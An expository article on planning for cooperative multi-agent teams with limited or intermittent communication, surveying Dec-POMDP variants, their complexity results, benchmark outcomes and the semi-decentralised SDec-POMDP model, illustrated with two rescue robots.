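# Cooperative planning with intermittent communication: how semi-decentralised multi-agent problems are modelled and benchmarked

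## Planning for a team that sees only parts of the situation

Cooperative multi-agent planning is the study of how to decide in advance what each member of a team should do when all of them pursue one goal and none of them sees the whole situation. The members, called agents, may be robots, aircraft, ships or software. The subject belongs to artificial intelligence and operations research. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) lists space rovers, helicopter flights, sensor networks and shared message channels among the field's applications. In all of these, the agents cannot always share everything they learn.

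Suppose two robots are searching a damaged building for a missing person. The walls block their radio signals, so they can't communicate from different rooms. The person is under a beam that takes both robots to lift. The first robot's microphone picks up faint knocking from the west. Going west is useful only if the second robot goes there too, but where the second robot goes depends on its own sensor readings, which the first robot can't access.

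Researchers have one precise model for teams whose members can never share their observations and another for teams whose members always can. Both models have the same components.

### The team without a radio

The standard model of a team that cannot exchange messages is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proposed it in work that dates from 2000. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, write it as a tuple $\langle I, S, \bar A, \bar O, T, O, R \rangle$, with these parts:

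- $I$ is a finite set of agents, here the two robots.
- $S$ is a finite set of states. A state describes everything that matters at one moment: which room each robot is in, where the person is, which doors have jammed.
- $\bar A$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action contains one action per agent, for instance "the first robot listens, the second goes through the door".
- $\bar O$ is the set of joint observations, again with one entry per agent: whatever each robot's own camera and microphone deliver.
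- $T(s' \mid s, \bar a)$, the transition function, is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the team takes joint action $\bar a$ in state $s$. Wheels slip, and a robot may stay where it was.
- $O(\bar o' \mid s', \bar a)$, the observation function, is the probability of joint observation $\bar o'$ when $\bar a$ has led to $s'$. An echo can make the knocking seem to come from the wrong side.
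- $R(s, \bar a)$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team. Lifting the beam earns a large one, and each further round of searching costs a little.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. The problem is cooperative because the robots share one reward; if each had its own, the model would describe a game.

Time runs in stages. At each stage every agent acts, the state changes, and every agent receives its own observation. The horizon $h$ is the number of stages that the plan covers. An agent's local history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received so far; the joint history contains the local histories of all the agents. A local policy maps each possible local history to an action. For the first robot, one entry might read: after listening, picking up a knock from the west and finding the west door jammed,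 try the corridor. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and its value is the total reward the team can expect from it,

$$V(\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s^t, \bar a^t) \,\middle|\, b^0, \bar\pi\right],$$

where $b^0$ gives the probability of each state at the start. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value. (For tasks with no fixed end, a discount factor shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.)

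All of this is planning rather than learning, because the planner has $T$, $O$ and $R$ before the robots set out. In reinforcement learning, the agents start without these functions and improve their policies by trial and error. Planning also lets one computer work out both policies together, using the floor plan, and load one into each robot, so only the execution has to be decentralised. Each robot can even carry a copy of the other's policy, but it lacks the other's history.

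### Constant sharing, and the belief that replaces the history

If the radio reaches every room, both robots can transmit what they did and observed after each stage, so both hold the joint history. This case is modelled as a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP), which has the same tuple as the Dec-POMDP and differs only in that agents can base their actions on the joint history. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) assumes communication without noise, cost or delay. Under that assumption, the team is equivalent to a central controller that receives joint observations and issues joint actions. The problem is then an ordinary single-agent POMDP, and the usual POMDP methods apply.

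Such a controller has no need to store the joint history. It can keep a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it after every stage:

$$p(s') = \sum_{s} b(s)\, T(s' \mid s, \bar a), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{p(s')\, O(\bar o' \mid s', \bar a)}{\sum_{x} p(x)\, O(\bar o' \mid x, \bar a)},$$

where $s$ and $x$ each run over all the states.

The quantity $p$ is the predicted probability of each new state, given the old belief $b$ and the joint action, before the sensor readings are considered. The numerator of the new belief $b'$ weights this prediction by how likely the joint observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the joint observation makes the results sum to one. When the first robot transmits that it detected a knock from the west, states with the person in a western room become more probable and the others less probable.

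The belief can replace the whole joint history because, by the Markov property, future rewards and observations depend only on the present state and future joint actions. If two joint histories lead to the same belief, the team has the same prospects after both, and the same joint action is best. An MPOMDP policy therefore maps beliefs to joint actions. The belief also stays the same size, one number per state, while the history gets longer at every stage.

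Without the radio, the robots can't do this update, because it needs the joint action and the joint observation, and each robot has only its own part of them. A robot could still calculate probabilities for the states from its local history if it knows the other robot's policy, but those probabilities are not enough to choose an action. Even if the first robot's calculation makes a western room nearly certain, whether it should go there depends on what the second robot does next, which depends on the second robot's history. So the first robot also needs probabilities for its partner's possible histories, and the number of histories multiplies with every stage. These probabilities in turn depend on the partner's policy, which the planner is still trying to choose. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012) make the same point from game theory in *MAA*, a paper first presented in 2005: nobody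 can call one agent's strategy good or bad by itself, because its worth depends on what the rest of the team does.

### How much harder the decentralised problem is

A deterministic local policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received. The agent's own past actions follow from the policy, so they add no cases. With two possible observations, there is one (empty) sequence at the first stage, two at the second and four at the third, for a total of $2^h - 1$ over a horizon of $h$ stages. With three actions available for each sequence, one agent has $3^{2^h-1}$ policies. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives the number of joint policies for $N$ agents as $3^{N(2^h-1)}$. For two agents, the numbers are as follows.

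| Horizon | Observation sequences per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 206 trillion |
| 5 | 31 | about 618 trillion | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

Szer and colleagues encountered this growth on a test problem of exactly this size. Their search algorithm discards a partial plan once an optimistic estimate of its value is no better than the value of a complete plan already found. It evaluated 252 pairs of policies at horizon 2, 105,228 at horizon 3, and about 945 million at horizon 4, a tiny fraction of the 206 trillion possible pairs. The pruning was very effective, but running times on their test problems still rose from milliseconds at horizon 2 to seconds at horizon 3 and up to several hours at horizon 4.

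A planning problem can have more policies than another and still be easier to solve. A central controller for the same two agents has nine joint actions and four joint observations, which gives it $9^{21}$ deterministic policies over three stages, or about $10^{20}$. The separated agents have only 4.8 million joint policies, but their problem is harder. The controller can work backwards from the last stage and choose the best joint action for each belief separately, because what it does after one joint history doesn't affect what it should do after another. For the separated agents, the planner has to weigh all the choices together, because the first robot's response to a knock must serve for every history the second robot might have at that moment, and each of the second robot's responses must serve for every history of the first.

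Bernstein and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this intuition precise. They asked whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number $K$, some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$. For any fixed team size of two or more agents, and a horizon shorter than the number of states, this question is NEXP-complete. That means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could settle in exponential time if it were allowed to guess a solution and then check it. For a single agent, the same question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

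The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a square floor and a stock of tile types, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. Each agent is shown one randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it without learning the other agent's position. If the two positions are the same, the tiles must match; if they are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules; and the corner must get a particular tile. The team loses a point if it breaks any of these conditions. The agents can be certain of losing no points only if their policies contain the same legal tiling of the entire floor, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. If the agents could first tell each other their positions, the problem would be much easier, because they would need to find only two tiles that suit those positions.

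No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This is proven, because NEXP contains problems that polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve, whereas the same limit is only probable for POMDPs. In the worst case, exact methods for Dec-POMDPs will most likely need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in the table. Exact methods for finite-horizon POMDPs need exponential time.

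*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) extends the comparison to teams that can communicate. If every agent can transmit its whole observation without penalty, the team's problem drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. The paper also proves that no policy then does better than sharing every observation, because an agent that has received all the observations can always work out what it would have done with fewer, and do that. The MPOMDP value is therefore an upper bound for any team with the same tuple. The Dec-POMDP value is a lower bound, because agents can ignore whatever they receive. If messages can carry a penalty, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, because a large enough penalty means that communicating is never worthwhile.

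These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. Karabulut and Braun show that when agents are interchangeable, a planner can track how many agents follow each policy without tracking which ones. Computation then grows only polynomially with the number of agents. The method helps only when there are more agents than policies, so it doesn't help with two robots, and computation still grows with the horizon as before. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) instead covers problems with deterministic moves and observations, and offers a solver for large cases that existing Dec-POMDP solvers cannot handle.

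### Communication without messages

A Dec-POMDP has no messages, but information can still pass between its agents. For example, if the first robot props open the door of every room it has searched, the second robot can learn that a room has been searched by seeing its open door. Al-Husseini and colleagues call this implicit communication, in which agents convey information through their actions and observations. In explicit communication, agents have separate actions for this purpose, such as sending a radio message. Pynadath and Tambe likewise class a team without messages as having no communication, but grant that its ordinary actions may work as signals.

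The Dec-POMDP can represent implicit communication without any extra components. The open door is part of the state, and seeing it is an observation. Since one planner chooses both policies, it can make an open door mean that a room has been searched, by having the first robot prop doors open only after a search and the second skip rooms with open doors. An optimal joint policy uses such signals wherever they increase the team's expected reward. The decentralised value therefore already includes everything the team can gain by signalling through its surroundings, and an estimate of a radio's value should count only the further improvement it brings.

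Sending explicit messages also takes time. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, where communicating takes time away from pushing, so frequent messages may be a mistake even when the channel works. Their planner has to decide what each robot should do between messages, when it has only its own sensors to rely on. Such a team is not directly described by either the Dec-POMDP, in which agents send no messages, or the MPOMDP, in which they share information constantly, and researchers have built a range of models for cases between the two.

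## Earlier models of costly, delayed and unreliable communication

Suppose the radio reaches every room of the building, but each transmission drains the robots' batteries. At every stage, each robot must decide where to go next and whether its latest readings are worth sending. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2008) models this situation as a Dec-POMDP-Com, which extends a Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages, $\Sigma$, and a cost function, $C_\Sigma$, that assigns a cost to each message and zero to staying silent.

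At each stage an agent acts, receives its observation and may then send a message. Its local policy has two parts:

$$\delta_i^A : O_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to A_i, \qquad \delta_i^\Sigma : O_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to \Sigma,$$

where $O_i^*$ contains every sequence of observations the agent could have received and $\Sigma^*$ every sequence of messages. The first part picks an action and the second picks a message. As with the propped-open doors, the planner can give a message whatever meaning helps the team most.

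The message alphabet makes the cost of communication explicit, but it doesn't let researchers describe any new problems. Seuken and Zilberstein prove that models with and without explicit messages are equally expressive and equally hard to solve. A modeller can always treat sending a message as an ordinary action. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, also points out the practical difficulty of having to list all the messages beforehand. If agents may want to transmit everything they have observed, the alphabet needs an entry for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations and ten stages, there are already 1,024 full-length sequences.

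### Working apart between exchanges

Adding a penalty for messages leaves the general problem as hard as the Dec-POMDP, so Goldman and Zilberstein look for an easier special case. They assume that each agent's movements and observations depend only on its own local state and actions, and that the agents' observations together identify the state of the world. The reward can still depend on what both agents do. The agents then need to exchange only their latest observations to know the whole state. When one agent transmits, the other replies, and the team incurs a single penalty for the exchange.

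Their model for this case is the Dec-SMDP-Com. ("SMDP" stands for semi-Markov decision process, in which one decision can cover several stages.) Starting from a state that both agents know, the planner gives each agent an option, which is a local policy that runs until it ends in a message. As soon as either agent transmits, both options end, both agents learn the new state, and each looks up its next option. The best achievable value from state $s$ at stage $t$ is

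$$V(s,t) = \max_{opt_1,\,opt_2} \sum_{k}\sum_{s'} P(s', t+k \mid s, t, opt_1, opt_2)\,\bigl[R(s, t, opt_1, opt_2, s', t+k) + V(s', t+k)\bigr].$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the first exchange comes after $k$ stages with the team in state $s'$, and $R$ is the expected reward up to that point, including the cost of the exchange. The agents always know the state when they choose an option, so this is a fully observable problem whose actions are options.

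The difficulty now lies in the number of options, which grows doubly exponentially with the horizon $T$. For two agents trying to meet on a map of 100 locations, with six actions each, Goldman and Zilberstein calculate that one step of their general algorithm could add $36^{100^{T-1}}$ nodes to the search.

Their second algorithm allows only options of the form "head for this local goal and report after $k$ stages", with the possible goals supplied in advance. It starts from any assignment of goals and reporting times to states. For each state, it then tries every pair of goals and every $k$, keeps any change that raises the value, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes time polynomial in the number of states. The result is guaranteed to be the best plan of this form, but it may not be the best plan overall.

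The algorithm was tested on a problem with two machines, one producing boxes and the other bags of cereal, each in two types. A box sells only with a bag of the same type. The machines worked for ten stages and could exchange information about their stocks for a fee. When each machine succeeded 80% of the time and the fee was 1, the algorithm averaged −17.9, against −21.0 for exchanging information at every stage and −11.0 for an ideal case with free exchanges. At a fee of 0.1, exchanging at every stage did slightly better than the algorithm (−12.0 against −12.4).

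At a fee of 10, the algorithm scored −81.8 and constant exchange scored −111.0, but machines that never communicated could not have scored below −20, because two machines working for ten stages incur a total penalty of 20. The algorithm, or its implementation, was therefore making far too many exchanges. When the fee is high, the baselines should include a team that never communicates as well as one that always does.

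### Messages that arrive late

Now suppose transmitting is free and the robots do it after every stage, but each transmission takes $k$ stages to arrive. The robots don't have to decide when to communicate. Each robot knows the joint history up to $k$ stages ago, plus its own history since then. If $k = 0$, this model is the MPOMDP, and if $k$ equals the horizon, nothing arrives in time to be useful.

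A delay of one stage is still manageable. In 2008, Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, showed that the value of a plan then depends only on the joint belief, as it does without delay. Let $Q(b, \bar a)$ be the expected reward from taking joint action $\bar a$ at belief $b$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $b'$ be the updated belief. The two cases are

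$$Q_0(b,\bar a) = R(b,\bar a) + \sum_{\bar o} P(\bar o \mid b,\bar a)\, \max_{\bar a'} Q_0(b',\bar a'),$$

$$Q_1(b,\bar a) = R(b,\bar a) + \max_{\beta} \sum_{\bar o} P(\bar o \mid b,\bar a)\, Q_1(b',\beta(\bar o)).$$

In the first equation, which has no delay, the team sees the joint observation and then picks the best joint action for it. In the second, the planner has to fix $\beta$ beforehand. $\beta$ contains one rule per agent that maps the agent's newest observation to an action. The delay changes the equation only by moving the maximisation outside the sum.

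With longer delays, each rule has to cover every sequence of $k$ observations that the agent's partner hasn't yet received. For an agent with two observations and three actions, there are 9 possible rules at a delay of one stage, 81 at two stages and 6,561 at three. The joint belief is also no longer sufficient for planning, a result that Spaan and colleagues credit to Varaiya and Walrand (1978).

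Real radio links don't have a fixed delay: most transmissions get through at once and some don't. Spaan and colleagues therefore combine the two cases. If $p$ is the probability that the observations arrive before the next action, then

$$Q(b,\bar a) = R(b,\bar a) + p\,F_0(b,\bar a) + (1-p)\,F_1(b,\bar a),$$

where $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the expected future rewards with prompt and with late arrival. The resulting policy has two entries for each situation: a joint action in case the observations arrive in time, and a set of individual rules in case they don't. This is exact when no delay exceeds one stage. During longer interruptions the agents act only on information they all have, and ignore their own new readings until the link returns. That keeps them coordinated, but it wastes what they observe in the meantime.

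The probability $p$ can depend on the state. If the signal is weak in some rooms, a robot's route affects whether it can communicate later, and the planner can take this into account. Spaan and colleagues tested this with two robots that had to reach the same corner of a small maze and then declare their arrival together. Each clockwise step carried a penalty of 0.1, and each counter-clockwise step a penalty of 0.15. The robots went clockwise both when sharing was prompt everywhere, with an average score of 5.73, and when it was late everywhere, with an average of 2.61. When sharing was late only on the clockwise route, they went counter-clockwise despite the larger penalty and averaged 5.22.

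In a larger maze, a policy computed for perfect communication did badly when information was always shared one stage late. A policy computed for $p = 0.5$ did well at every value of $p$ tested, so allowing even roughly for communication failure can be much safer than ignoring it.

### Deciding when to speak

In Roth's method, agents decide whether to communicate while they execute the plan. The planner solves the problem as an MPOMDP, as if communication were free, and the agents then try to follow that policy while sending as few messages as they can.

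Without messages, the agents can't compute the joint belief that the policy requires. Each agent keeps a tree of all the joint histories the team might have had, with a probability and a belief for each. The agents build their trees only from information they all have, so the trees are identical. Each agent then picks the joint action with the highest expected value across the whole tree and carries out its own part. This keeps their actions consistent with each other, but an agent can't use its own observations until it has sent them.

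To decide whether to communicate, an agent copies the tree and removes every history that conflicts with what it has observed. If the smaller tree leads to a different joint action, and the expected gain exceeds the cost of a message, the agent broadcasts its observations.

Roth tried this on the two-agent tiger problem, a standard test in which one door hides a tiger and another a treasure. Each agent can listen or open a door, and in this version listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 70% of the time. The team gains 20 if both agents open the treasure door. It loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, 100 if they open different doors, and 2 if both listen. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once does not send a message, because the team would listen again anyway. After hearing it on the left twice, the agent calculates a value of 34.2 for opening the right door together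 and 32.8 for listening again. The penalty for a message is close to zero here, so the agent sends one. If its partner has heard the tiger on the right twice, the partner replies and they continue listening.

The results come from 20,000 runs of six stages each:

| Team | Average reward | Messages per run | Observations sent per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicates at every stage | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
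| Follows Roth's rule | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Communicates at random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |

The second and third teams sent almost the same number of observations, so the difference of about 7.5 between them comes from timing. If agents using this method never sent anything, they would listen at every stage and lose about 9.4, given the discount factor of 0.9. The team following the rule still does worse than the team that always communicates, because one agent has to hear two matching sounds before it communicates, which often requires an extra round of listening.

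The rule is also short-sighted because it values actions as if all communication after the current stage were free. The tree still includes histories in which the partner would have communicated, so an agent learns nothing from its partner's silence.

### Asking, and places where asking works

An agent can also ask for information instead of volunteering it. Melo, Spaan and Witwicki proposed QueryPOMDP in *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs* (2012), a model in which an agent can ask for another agent's local state at a penalty. Each agent plans separately, assuming that its teammates act as they would if every agent could see everything. This makes the teammates a predictable part of the environment, so the agent has an ordinary single-agent POMDP to solve, with queries among its actions.

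The assumption is wrong, since the teammates don't see everything, but it does little harm when agents rarely affect each other. The test problems were mazes where two robots headed for separate goals, with a penalty of 20 if they met in certain narrow places. Each query carried a penalty of 0.1. Queries succeeded 80% of the time in marked areas and never elsewhere.

In one small maze, QueryPOMDP averaged 5.13, close to the 5.79 of robots with full observability. Robots that never asked averaged −1.83, and robots that asked at every stage averaged 1.96. In a larger maze called "cit", robots that never asked did as well as those with full observability (both about 5.31). QueryPOMDP was statistically indistinguishable from them at 5.26, while robots that asked at every stage averaged 3.29. The query penalty accounts for almost all of that loss, since with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty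 of 0.1 at every stage adds up to about $0.1/(1-0.95) = 2$. In the small maze, robots that asked on a fixed schedule also fell back on a policy that ignored the other robot when a query failed, so their low scores reflect this fallback as well as bad timing.

Melo and colleagues compare their model with interaction-driven Markov games, which Melo developed with Spaan in 2008 and with Veloso in 2011. In these games, too, communication depends on location. Each agent plans for itself over most of the map, but agents share their states in areas where they affect one another, such as doorways. The model assumes that this sharing always happens and is error-free. QueryPOMDP makes neither assumption, and a robot may decide that a query isn't worthwhile, even at a doorway.

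### Sending a suggestion instead of the evidence

*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) has agents suggest what the group should do without giving all their reasons, as people working together often do. After each observation, every agent sends the joint action that would be best based only on its own belief. These messages are free and always arrive.

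The receiver uses a suggestion to narrow down what the sender might believe. It keeps a set of beliefs the sender might hold and knows the policy that turns the sender's beliefs into suggestions, so it can discard every belief that would have led to a different suggestion. It then multiplies its own belief by its estimate of the sender's, state by state, rescales the result to sum to one, and looks up a joint action in the MPOMDP policy. In the experiments, one agent did this for the whole team and announced the final joint action.

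On their version of the tiger problem, which has a longer horizon than Roth's and a different sound accuracy, suggestions scored 58.5, compared with 59.5 for sharing every observation and 13.5 for the best published result without communication. Suggestions did less well on a rover problem in which the team started with no information about its state. They scored 19.8, compared with 23.9 for full sharing and 16.4 for a team commanded by one agent using only its own observations. Very different beliefs can lead to the same suggestion, and the receiver can't tell which belief the sender holds. When the agents instead sent the number of the policy region containing their belief, which is more specific than an action, the score rose to 23.9.

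Asmar and Kochenderfer also found that pooling observations gains little on several standard test problems, so they made some of them harder. On a two-agent problem about sharing a broadcast channel, one agent controlling both scored 9.4 using only its own observations, the same as with full sharing. A central controller can score much higher than separate agents because it can coordinate their actions, even if the extra observations are worth nothing.

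### When communication makes planning tractable

Control theorists describe a team by its information structure, meaning who knows what, and when. To classify these structures, they treat each agent at each stage as a separate decision-maker. A structure is quasi-classical if every decision-maker knows everything known to the earlier decision-makers whose actions affect it, directly or indirectly. It is strictly quasi-classical if every decision-maker also knows those actions. Any other structure is non-classical.

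The robots without a radio have a non-classical information structure, because the second robot can come across a door that the first has propped open without knowing what the first had heard when it decided to do so. If all observations arrive one stage late, the structure is quasi-classical, because by the time the first robot's action can affect the second, the second has received everything the first knew when it acted. With a delay of two stages, the second robot can see the effects of an action before it receives the observations that led to it.

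Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, ask when a team can efficiently work out what to do and what to share. In their model, a fixed protocol shares some information automatically, and agents can share more at a communication cost. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the automatic sharing leaves a non-classical information structure, even when the team's joint observations are informative about the state. High communication costs can keep the agents from sharing enough to repair it.

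A quasi-classical start isn't enough either, because the extra sharing can destroy it. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that prevent this:

- An agent's decision about what to share depends only on information that all the agents already have.
- Actions with no effect on the state don't enter what agents later know.
- For each agent, the joint observations of all the others can distinguish any two different beliefs about the state.

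They also require that substantially different beliefs lead to substantially different joint observations. They then split each stage into a communication step and an action step, and convert the problem into a Dec-POMDP in which the probabilities computed from shared information don't depend on the agents' earlier strategies, so a planner doesn't have to list all those strategies. For several examples that meet the conditions, they prove that planning and learning take quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential, roughly like $n^{\log n}$ for a problem of size $n$.

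The first condition is restrictive because an agent can transmit a private observation but can't base the decision to transmit on its content. This rules out Roth's method, in which an agent communicates exactly when it has observed something that would change the plan. Liu and colleagues prove that without the condition, finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP.

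### How the models differ

In most of these models, the chance to communicate does not depend on where the agents are. The exceptions are the most relevant to the SDec-POMDP because its sharing rule can depend on both states and actions. Al-Husseini and colleagues use formal proofs to connect the SDec-POMDP to earlier models.

| Model | What agents share | What triggers sharing | Can actions change later chances to communicate? |
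|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP-Com | Messages from a fixed alphabet | An agent pays to send one | No, the price depends only on the message |
| Dec-SMDP-Com | Latest observations, which reveal the state | One agent pays and both exchange | No |
| Fixed delay of $k$ stages | All histories, $k$ stages late | Automatic | No |
| Stochastic delay | All histories, promptly or late | Automatic, with a random delay | Yes, if the delay depends on the state |
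| Roth's rule | The sender's unsent observations | The expected gain exceeds the cost | No |
| QueryPOMDP | Another agent's local state | An agent pays to ask | Yes, if queries work only in some places |
| Interaction-driven Markov games | Local states | Agents are where they affect each other | Yes, by entering or leaving those areas |
| Action suggestions | A recommended joint action | Automatic, at every stage | No |
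| Liu and colleagues' model | Selected parts of each agent's history | A fixed protocol, plus paid sharing | No, the channel is always open |

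## The semi-decentralised model: sharing that depends on states and actions

Suppose the robots' radio works only in the stairwell. Each robot searches its own part of the building, and when both are in the stairwell they exchange everything they have done and observed since their last contact. When choosing routes, the planner now has to weigh the time a trip back to the stairwell takes against the useful information the robots may exchange there. Al-Husseini and colleagues designed the semi-decentralised POMDP (SDec-POMDP) for teams like this. Its tuple is $\langle I, S, \bar A, \bar O, F, T, O, R \rangle$, which is the Dec-POMDP tuple plus $F$, a probability distribution for the time until agents can next share.

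### A random wait until the next contact

The idea comes from semi-Markov decision processes, which Goldman and Zilberstein also built on. Suppose a hospital robot sets off for another ward. The trip may take two minutes or nine, depending on the lifts, and the robot has nothing to decide until it ends. The model describes the length and the outcome of the trip together:

$$Q(\mathcal{T} \le \tau, s' \mid s, a) = F(\tau \mid s, a)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \tau).$$

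The left side is the probability that the trip ends within time $\tau$ and leaves the robot in state $s'$. On the right, $F$ is the probability that the trip takes no longer than $\tau$, and $T$ gives the probability of each outcome. The process is called "semi-Markov" because $F$ can be any distribution. In an ordinary Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the process has been there.

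Al-Husseini and colleagues keep this structure, but their agents are waiting for a chance to share. The communication sojourn time $\tau_i$ is the time until agent $i$ is next able to share, and zero means that it can share now. If $\bar\tau$ lists the current sojourn times of all the agents, the probability that the next state is $s'$ and that the new sojourn times are no longer than $\bar\tau'$ is

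$$\underbrace{T(s' \mid s, \bar a, \bar\tau)}_{\text{next state}} \times \underbrace{F(\bar\tau' \mid s', \bar a', \bar\tau)}_{\text{next wait}},$$

where $\bar a'$ is the joint action that follows $\bar a$. The chance of contact can therefore depend on where the agents have ended up, what they do there and how long they already had to wait. Including the old wait makes countdowns possible. If a jammer blocks the radio for exactly three stages, $\tau_i$ falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

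Other formulas define $F$ slightly differently. In Al-Husseini and colleagues' value recursion, it depends on the old state and the joint action just taken. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Scalable Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini and Singh, 2026) defines it as the probability that an agent stays out of contact for a duration $\tau$. These differences matter little in practice, because the rules for sharing depend only on whether $\tau_i$ is zero. The planning algorithm takes $F$ as two lists, one of states and one of joint actions in which agents can share, and sharing can also fail with some probability. For the robots, the first list contains every state in which both are in the stairwell.

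### The blackboard and the selectors

The agents share through a blackboard. The name comes from early speech-recognition software, in which separate programs posted partial results in a common store. The blackboard has a memory $m_c$, and each agent has a private memory $m_i$. After every stage, three selector functions determine what each agent receives:

| Selector | In contact ($\tau_i = 0$) | Out of contact ($\tau_i > 0$) |
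|---|---|---|
| Memory, $f_i$ | $m_c$ | $\varnothing$ |
| Action, $g_i$ | $a_j$ for each agent $j$ in contact | $a_i$ |
| Observation, $h_i$ | $o_j$ for each agent $j$ in contact | $o_i$ |

The memory selector $f_i$ gives an agent the contents of the blackboard if it is in contact and nothing otherwise. The action selector $g_i$ gives it the latest actions of all agents in contact, or only its own action if it is out of contact. The observation selector $h_i$ does the same for observations (and has nothing to do with the horizon $h$). The blackboard has matching selectors $f_c$, $g_c$ and $h_c$, which collect the private memories, latest actions and latest observations of the agents in contact. All of this is then appended to the memories:

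$$m_i' = m_i\, f_i\, g_i\, h_i, \qquad m_c' = m_c\, f_c\, g_c\, h_c.$$

Agents can share information without being in contact at the same moment. If the first robot reached a base station alone at stage 2, it could leave its history on the blackboard, and the second could read it on reaching the station at stage 5. The stairwell radio doesn't allow this, because it works only when both robots are there.

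The policy has two parts as well:

$$a_i = [\pi_c(m_c)]_i \ \text{ in contact}, \qquad a_i = \pi_i(m_i) \ \text{ out of contact}.$$

The blackboard policy $\pi_c$ maps the shared memory to a joint action, and each agent in contact carries out its own part of it. An agent out of contact follows its local policy $\pi_i$, using its private memory. The planner computes all these policies in advance. If $\bar a$ is the joint action they select, the expected reward from any point on is

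$$V(m_c, \bar m, \bar\tau, s) = R(s, \bar a) + \gamma \sum_{\bar\tau'} F(\bar\tau' \mid s, \bar a) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \bar a) \sum_{\bar o'} O(\bar o' \mid s', \bar a)\, V(m_c', \bar m', \bar\tau', s').$$

The formula adds the reward for the team's joint action to the discount factor $\gamma$ times the expected future value. This expectation averages over who will be in contact, what the next state will be and what the agents will observe, with the memories updated for each combination. Al-Husseini and colleagues also sum over possible new memories, but the update rules leave only one possibility. They omit $\bar\tau$ from the arguments of $V$, although the choice between the two kinds of policy depends on it.

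The robots get no reward for contact itself. Going back to the stairwell raises the value of a plan only if the robots then act better by enough to make up for the travel time.

### Two robots over four stages

Suppose two robots are in contact at the first and last of four stages. At stage 1 they both listen in the stairwell, and only the first robot detects a knock from the west. At stage 2 the first robot goes west and finds a jammed door, while the second goes east and finds an empty room. At stage 3 the first robot listens at the door and detects another knock, while the second searches another empty room. At stage 4 they both return to the stairwell.

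Let $x_t$ be the first robot's action and observation at stage $t$, and $y_t$ the second robot's. The memories after each stage, without repeated entries, are as follows.

| Stage | In contact? | First robot's memory | Second robot's memory | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $x_1 y_1$ | $x_1 y_1$ | $x_1 y_1$ |
| 2 | No | $x_1 y_1 x_2$ | $x_1 y_1 y_2$ | $x_1 y_1$ |
| 3 | No | $x_1 y_1 x_2 x_3$ | $x_1 y_1 y_2 y_3$ | $x_1 y_1$ |
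| 4 | Yes | $x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4\, y_1 y_2 y_3 y_4$ | $x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4\, y_1 y_2 y_3 y_4$ | $x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4\, y_1 y_2 y_3 y_4$ |

The blackboard policy uses $x_1 y_1$ to send the robots in different directions at stage 2. For the next two decisions, each robot follows its local policy, and the second robot doesn't know about the jammed door. After stage 4, the blackboard policy has all eight entries and can send both robots to force the door together.

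At that point the robots can also replace their shared history with a belief, as an MPOMDP team does. They are then in the same position as a team that starts with that belief and has fewer stages left. Al-Husseini and Singh use this in their planning method, where an agent out of contact chooses its action from the last shared belief and its private history since then. At stage 3, for example, the first robot needs only the belief from stage 1 and $x_2 x_3$.

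The update formula as printed gives a slightly different result from the table at stage 4. In the formula, agents copy the blackboard as it was before the update, so the first robot would receive $x_1 y_1$ again and the newest entries $x_4 y_4$, but not $y_2 y_3$. Its next action would still use everything, because the blackboard policy reads the updated blackboard. But if contact then broke off, the first robot would have to continue without the second robot's findings from stages 2 and 3. The table assumes that the blackboard updates first and the agents then copy the new version. This matches Al-Husseini and Singh's description, in which the agents' histories merge whenever they return to contact.

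### What agents learn from contact and from silence

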